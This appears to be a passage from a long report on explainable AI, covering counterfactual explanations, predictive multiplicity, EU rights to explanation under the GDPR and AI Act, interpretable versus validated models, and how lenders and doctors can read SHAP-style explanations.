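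An explanation can help a person contest a decision because they learn which reason to answer. In an example from Huang and Grote, a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual explanation attributes the risk to his diet. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. He can argue that the general pattern doesn't apply to him if he knows enough medicine to see the connection.

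To justify using new facts, Freiesleben and colleagues offer a theorem that ideal decisions based on more evidence are, on average, wrong no more often than those based on less. The theorem counts all errors equally, which works for a threshold of 0.50 but can fail for others. Suppose a lender requires a chance of repaying above 0.90, and every applicant has a chance of 0.92. The lender approves everyone and is wrong about 8% of them. New evidence shows that half the applicants have a chance of 0.96 and half 0.88. The lender refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and is wrong about 46% of all applicants.

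The principle still holds if errors are weighted by their cost. A threshold of 0.90 implies that a default costs nine times as much as turning away a good customer. If turning away a good customer costs 1 unit, the new evidence lowers the average cost per applicant from 0.72 to 0.62.

The principle is harder to apply than to prove. The lender's model has no input for a signed job contract, so the reviewer has to judge how much the contract raises the chance of repayment. Applicants will also mostly submit facts that help them, so the reviewer should ask about facts that might not, such as whether the new job has a trial period.

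### When equally good models disagree

The remaining kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models give the same person different predictions. Suppose a lender trains 100 models that differ only in choices it has no good reason to prefer, such as the random seed. Seventy refuse the applicant and 30 approve her. If she should be refused, 30 models are wrong about her, and if she should be approved, 70 are. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. In general,

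$$P(\hat d\neq d)\;\ge\;\min\{P(\hat d=1),\,P(\hat d=0)\}$$

where $\hat d$ is the decision of a randomly drawn model and $d$ is the one that her features justify.

Under the formula, a single dissenting model out of 100 gives a bound of only 1%. This partly meets the objection that every refusal would be open to appeal because some model will always disagree. Freiesleben and colleagues also want the lender to draw the models at random and without regard to the applicant's features, so nobody can search for a model that approves her. The number of models also matters, because if one in ten equally good models would approve her, a sample of ten has a 35% chance of containing none that do.

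The 30% is the chance that the lender's procedure picks a model that is wrong about the applicant, before anyone knows what that model decides. Once the lender has refused her, the 70 refusing models may all be right and the 30 approving ones wrong, so the reviewer needs other evidence about whether she deserves approval to estimate the chance that the refusal is wrong. Even if that chance were 30%, the refusal would more likely be right than wrong. A split like this is a good reason to look at the case again, but not enough by itself to reverse the decision.

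If the estimates behind the split all lie between 0.48 and 0.52, the models are consistent and the applicant is close to the threshold. If the estimates range from 0.20 to 0.80, the training data contain little useful information about people like her, and other evidence becomes much more valuable. Consistent estimates can still be wrong, because 100 models trained on the same faulty records can share the same error.

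### What a counterfactual can do for an appeal

Huang and Grote set a lower standard than Freiesleben and colleagues. They ask whether information shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it is not enough to overturn the decision. A strange counterfactual could therefore get an applicant a review, even if the reviewer then upholds the decision.

Counterfactuals are strongest as evidence of discrimination. Suppose an applicant learns that the lender would have approved her if she had been a man, with everything else the same. She doesn't need to show that she would have repaid, because it was wrong for the decision to depend on her sex. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave ethical grounds like this aside, so their argument doesn't count against this use. A counterfactual that is faithful to the model can show that the decision itself was wrong if the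 law forbids using the feature it changes.

Most explanations don't show directly that a decision was wrong. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. To show that his rejection was wrong, he would need to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. But he would also have to show that his disorder had lowered his result and was not relevant to the job.

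An applicant may also never receive the counterfactual she needs. The software might tell Behm that more work experience would have got him an interview, which could also be true. Checking one protected feature at a time can miss discrimination, because a model might still reject an applicant if she were white, or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Five protected features with two values each give 31 possible combinations of changes to check. If the model discriminates through a proxy such as postcode, checking all 31 may not reveal it.

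Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model their own what-if questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The number of questions would have to be limited, since enough answers could let someone copy the model or infer private information from it. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend limited what-if access, mainly so applicants can test corrected data.

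### What European law requires

The GDPR has special rules for decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. When such a decision is necessary for a contract or relies on the person's consent, she has the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

The main judgment on what the Austrian customer must be told is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). She had been refused a phone contract worth €10 a month because of her poor credit score. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose much more, including the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule.

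The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, mainly so that she could contest the decision. It did not adopt the expert's list, but it did require the explanation to let her understand which of her data the system used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. However, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

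The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain why the customer's good score differed from the assessment the phone company had used, if the Austrian court confirmed that it did. A company that claims a trade secret must show the protected information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

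The AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. According to RGPD's *Article 86*, a person can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must significantly affect her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses. Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it can also cover a decision by a loan officer who relies on a model's output.

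Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it is unsettled whether a loan applicant can use it yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The amended *Article 113* limits this delay to three sections of Chapter III, and the European Commission's *Article 86* places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until those rules apply. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to a list of systems in an annex to the Act, which already includes credit assessment.

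### Whether common explanations meet these duties

Lenders can reasonably argue that these explanations satisfy the law, especially if they are counterfactuals. The Court's suggestion about changes in a person's data comes close to describing a counterfactual. Counterfactuals are easy to understand and don't disclose the formula, and a lender can check that one is true of the model by running the model on the changed data. A lender can also point out that the law entitles people to an explanation, not proof that the decision was wrong. For Article 86, a short list of the features that counted most might cover the main elements of the decision.

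Freiesleben and colleagues reply that explanations alone are not an adequate effort to comply with the GDPR, because they don't give people sufficient grounds to contest a decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC takes a similar view of the AI Act in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), which says that explanations under Article 86 must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively.

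A single counterfactual probably doesn't meet even the judgment's requirements. It includes only the features that would have to change, so an applicant who learns that she needed more savings doesn't learn that the model also used her age. Feature attributions cover more of the data, but SHAP and LIME may identify different features as the main ones. No explanation method can describe the AI system's role in the procedure, such as whether the loan officer was free to overrule it, so the lender has to supply that information.

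Common methods can therefore provide part of the required explanation, but a person who wants to contest a decision needs more. EU law supports requests for some of the evidence she might seek much more clearly than requests for the rest.

| What the applicant asks for | Support in EU law |
|---|---|
| Her recorded data | Explicit right of access under the GDPR |
| The effect of changing her data | The Court says this may be a sufficient explanation, but does not mention a right to put her own questions to the model |
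| A chance to submit a neglected fact | Right to express her point of view, in the automated decisions described above |
| Predictions from other equally good models | No explicit right; Freiesleben and colleagues infer one partly from a GDPR recital about minimising the risk of errors |

The last request is also the most expensive, because the lender would have to train several models and make sure each meets the same standards of fairness and accountability. Freiesleben and colleagues respond that if a lender can't give people enough evidence to contest a decision, it may be questionable whether the lender should automate the decision at all. The cost may be smaller than it seems, though, since the lender could use the same models for every applicant.

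## What evidence to ask for and how to read an explanation

A hospital or lender that doubts a model's explanations could instead choose a model simple enough to read, or demand proof that the predictions are accurate and disregard the explanations. Both alternatives have prominent advocates, but each leaves some of the five premises unsupported.

### Using models that people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for replacing black boxes with interpretable models. Its main example is COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending that needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. The simpler model predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two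 or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

A judge who reads those rules can see that they ignore the seriousness of the present charge. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. A short model also needs fewer entries, so clerical mistakes are less likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of files with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

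Rudin rejects the common assumption that readable models are less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features, such as a loan file. When she helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to interpret the results improved the predictions more than the choice of algorithm did, because it helped the team correct problems in the data. Her case is weaker for images, where she accepts that interpretability is much harder to define. She also concedes that readable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that a company could hardly make money from a model that is just a list of three rules.

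Rudin suggests two possible laws. One would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The other would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A hospital or bank can ask for that comparison without waiting for a law.

Cynthia Rudin objects that post hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. This applies to approximations such as LIME, but not to a counterfactual that a lender has confirmed by rerunning the model. Such a counterfactual is true but leaves a lot out.

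Haufe and colleagues object that people can misread simple models too, though they accept that a model with few features leaves fewer to investigate. A doctor could misread even the short formula in the blood-marker example, which uses sex only to correct the marker. A readable model therefore satisfies premise 1, that the explanation describes the model, but a reader still needs evidence about the data and the world. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) also cites evidence that people can be worse at detecting a model's errors when it is transparent, possibly because they have too much information to process.

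### Relying on tested performance

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, uses the term "Validation View" for the position that doctors may use a black box if it has passed the kinds of test required of drugs and medical devices. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, hold this view, arguing that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients and that developers should instead test models on many different populations. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, also argue that opacity is less of an obstacle to knowledge than many scholars believe.

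Supporters of using AI models that no one can explain often compare them with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this was false.

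The comparison with drugs has limits. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) replies that medicine already demands more understanding of some tools than of others. For instance, only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the machines can fail in ways the operator has to control. A model's accuracy can also change when a hospital buys a new scanner, as the COVID-19 models showed, so a test at one hospital may be a poor guide to the model's accuracy at another.

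Even a well-tested model may not improve decisions. Amann and colleagues describe a system in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of these cases, and on past recordings the system found more of them, faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers with the system did not recognise a significantly larger share of cases than those without it, because they rarely acted adequately on its alerts.

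The lack of explanations may be one reason, but the system also raised many false alarms. Cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of the calls. Suppose there are 100 in 10,000 calls, and the system detects 85 of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the other calls. It would raise 198 false alarms, so about seven in ten alerts would be wrong. The system also gave no confidence level, which might have helped dispatchers more than highlighted words. The trial supports the Validation View in one respect, since only testing dispatchers and the system together revealed the problem.

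Holm's own objection concerns decisions that doctor and patient make together. His example is an imagined AI that recommends a double mastectomy. Its proven accuracy gives the doctor a reason to believe the recommendation, but the patient also needs to know why this option is better than the others. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes being justified in believing an output from being justified in acting on it.

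Holm is right that the patient needs more than an accuracy figure. To choose between treatments, she needs to know how patients like her fared under each one, including the side effects. A feature attribution might not give her this information, because knowing that tumour size counted for more than age doesn't tell her how those patients fared.

### The case for keeping explanations

Cinà and colleagues argue that thorough testing should be the default for every medical model, and that whether a model also needs explanations depends on its use. Software that speeds up image reconstruction may not need them, but a doctor who has to evaluate the reasons for a predicted complication may. They also think explanations can save money, because a developer can discard a clinically implausible model before paying for a trial. Such screening is useful for catching shortcuts, but a developer who discarded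 every model that looked implausible would also lose good ones, such as the blood-marker model.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that explanations can be valuable without reproducing a model's exact reasoning, because they can improve users' practical understanding of the model, make doctors who use it more accurate, and help doctors justify their decisions. The experiments on users only modestly support the claim about accuracy, since users were on average very slightly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone. Whether an explanation helps justify a decision depends on what the doctor claims. She can use it to point to evidence that a colleague can check, but if it is unfaithful, it can't show what the model relied on.

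### How often researchers test explanations with people

Many of these claims are about people, but researchers seldom test them with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned human testing or feedback in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, included an evaluation of the method with people.

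The true share is probably higher, because the search missed human studies if the paper's title and abstract didn't describe them in the expected words. An earlier review cited by Suh and colleagues found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences evaluated their methods with users. Suh and colleagues reply that even if their own figure were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%.

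The studies that do involve people are often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and many studies only asked participants whether they found the method explainable. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) examined 607 papers with user studies and found that most lacked a baseline for comparison. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging Faces Validation Gap* reports that 178 of 371 cancer imaging publications didn't validate their explanations. Experts or users judged the explanations in 104, and only 10 used quantitative measures.

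A small change in the design of a study can reverse its conclusion. An earlier experiment with three professional fraud analysts found that explanations made them more accurate. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. Fraud made up 15% of the transactions instead of half, analysts could refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and the main measure was lost revenue, so costlier mistakes counted for more. Some explanations were placebos that listed random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

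| Shown to the analyst | Possible revenue lost | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Transaction and risk score | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| Also a SHAP explanation | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| Also a TreeInterpreter explanation | 10.0% | 66 seconds |
| Also a LIME explanation | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
| Also random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
| Also irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

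The risk score saved time. None of the explanations significantly reduced losses, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts down. The real explanations made the analysts more confident, so a questionnaire would have suggested that they were working. The experiment had only three analysts, who saw the conditions one after another, so it can't show how other people would respond. But it included every analyst who did this job for the merchant, so it answered the merchant's own question fairly well.

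### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

The EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The Act does not specify how accurate an explanation must be or how to test one. The European Commission's expert group on AI had earlier taken a milder position. According to Amann and colleagues, the group considered explanations useful but not essential, and said a system without them needs other forms of transparency, such as detailed documentation of its data and limits.

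Haufe and colleagues (April 2026) find existing guidance too abstract for an organisation to work out how to use explanations in a particular case. That guidance includes guidelines from the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, and a preliminary German standard on explainability. They want developers to start with what a particular user needs to know, turn that into a formal definition of a correct explanation, and only then design a method and test it on data with known answers.

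Medical reporting standards are more specific, but they mainly concern the evidence for the predictions. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (Basile, Villaschi and colleagues, 2026) recommends TRIPOD+AI for studies of prediction models, CONSORT-AI for reports of clinical trials and SPIRIT-AI for trial plans. A complete report makes a weak study easier to recognise but doesn't make it stronger. The paper also asks for tests on data from other places or periods, randomised trials of clinical benefit, and continued monitoring, because a model that predicts death accurately today may be obsolete in five years. A buyer should therefore ask when the model was last tested as well as how it performed.

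### Matching the evidence to the use

The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* argues that many of the field's problems arise because the field has not established what an explanation is supposed to do. The evidence a reader needs depends on that purpose.

| Use of the explanation | Evidence about the method | Evidence about the data | Evidence about users | Who should supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
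| Finding faults in a model | It reveals similar faults that testers planted | Results on external test data | Developers find a planted fault without a hint | The developer |
| Advising a client how to get a different decision | The decision changes when the lender reruns the model with the proposed changes | The client's record is correct | Clients know that the advice concerns the model | The lender |
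| Choosing an intervention | No test of the method is enough | A randomised trial, or a defensible causal analysis | Staff can carry out the intervention as tested | Whoever proposes the intervention |
| Defending a decision | The lender fixed the method and settings beforehand, and direct tests of the model agree | Outcomes for comparable people | Reviewers catch more wrong predictions with the explanation than without it | The lender, with an independent auditor |

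**Finding faults.** An explanation used to find faults needs the least evidence behind it, because a false lead only wastes some of the developer's time. The developer should still confirm a lead before acting on it. If a hiring model gives weight to sex, for instance, retraining it without sex and comparing the errors for each group will help show whether the model was only using sex to cancel noise in other inputs. A hospital that buys a model usually can't retrain it, so the contract should at least let its staff run the model on edited cases.

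People easily mistake advice about a model for advice about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, asked people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Some participants read counterfactual explanations from an AI that predicted salaries, including that it would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. These participants were more likely to think that the factors the AI used caused differences in salary. In a second experiment, a warning that AI systems capture correlations, not necessarily causes, weakened the effect. A lender advising a client should include a similar warning and say how long the advice will remain valid, because the lender may replace the model before the client has saved the money.

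**Choosing an intervention.** Even Cinà and colleagues, who defend explanations, agree that these generally provide no evidence about treatment effects. A hospital can use explanations to choose what to study next, but it needs a trial or a causal analysis before it changes patients' care.

**Defending a decision.** A lender that refuses applicants with a predicted repayment chance of 0.40 should be able to show that fewer than half of such applicants repay. If their true repayment rate is 40%, the lender needs outcomes for about 200 of them to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below half. Lending to 200 people it would normally refuse would lead to about 120 defaults. Few lenders will want to pay for that, but a lender without such data should admit that its estimate for these applicants is largely untested.

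### Eight sentences about one refusal

In the loan example, SHAP assigned −0.18 to the applicant's income and −0.12 to her debt, which together lowered the prediction from the average of 0.70 to 0.40. A reviewer might write any of the following sentences in the applicant's file.

| Sentence | Do the scores justify it? | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Her income and debt together account for a prediction 0.30 below average." | Yes | None |
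| "SHAP attributes more of that gap to her income than to her debt." | Yes | None |
| "Her income was the main reason for the refusal." | Only with further evidence | A definition of "main reason", and the same ranking from other suitable methods and reference groups |
| "With £5,000 less debt, she would have got the loan." | Only with further evidence | A rerun of the model with only the debt changed |
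| "Most people with this income and debt fail to repay." | Only with further evidence | Repayment records that include people the lender would normally refuse |
| "Earning more would make her a safer borrower." | No attribution can | Evidence that income affects repayment |
| "The lender did not discriminate against her." | No attribution can | Tests on files that differ only in a protected attribute, and a comparison of decisions and errors between groups |
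| "She would have defaulted." | No attribution can | None can settle it, because she never got the loan |

The sentences that need no further evidence still depend on the software calculating the scores correctly. The reviewer should record which SHAP version and reference group the software used.

Neither her income nor her debt alone would have led to a refusal. The model's average prediction is 0.60 when only her income is known and 0.66 when only her debt is known, and both are above the 0.50 threshold. The reviewer can't work this out from the scores, and the sentence about the main reason is the most tempting one to write because −0.18 is clearly the larger score. A more accurate letter would give the combination of income and debt as the reason. The lender already has the figures to support that, because SHAP uses them to calculate the scores.

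### When an explanation looks wrong or right

How much an odd explanation should worry a reader depends on how often correct predictions also have odd explanations. Suppose a model is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, and its explanations look odd for 30% of the wrong predictions and 10% of the correct ones. Then 140 explanations look odd, and 80 of them accompany correct predictions.

| Explanation | Wrong predictions | Right predictions | Share wrong |
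|---|---|---|---|
| Looks odd | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| Looks sensible | 140 | 720 | 16% |

In this example, an odd explanation more than doubles the chance of an error, but the prediction is still more likely to be right than wrong. A sensible explanation lowers the chance of an error only from 20% to 16%. A buyer can ask the developer to measure how often explanations look odd when predictions are right and when they are wrong. Specialists would rate a sample of explanations without knowing which predictions were right, and the developer would compare their ratings with the recorded outcomes.

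A reader who sees an odd explanation should first check the record for errors, such as a mistyped debt, which are easy to find and correct. If the record is right, someone can rerun the explanation with a different random sample or reference group to see whether the odd feature still appears. If it does, changing that feature and rerunning the model will show whether the prediction depends on it. A prediction that depends on the feature may still be sound, because the feature may cancel noise or reflect a real pattern that experts don't yet know about. Haufe and colleagues warn that experts may therefore reject correct explanations. The reader should report the odd feature to whoever maintains the model and decide the current case on other evidence.

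A sensible explanation is harder to deal with because nothing prompts the reader to check it. A doctor can protect herself by writing down her own diagnosis before she sees the model's, and by looking for relevant facts the model never received. She can also ask for the explanation of a diagnosis the model rejected. Rudin shows a picture of a dog whose heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. If the heatmaps for pneumonia and heart failure highlight the same part of the lung, they give the doctor no reason to prefer either diagnosis.
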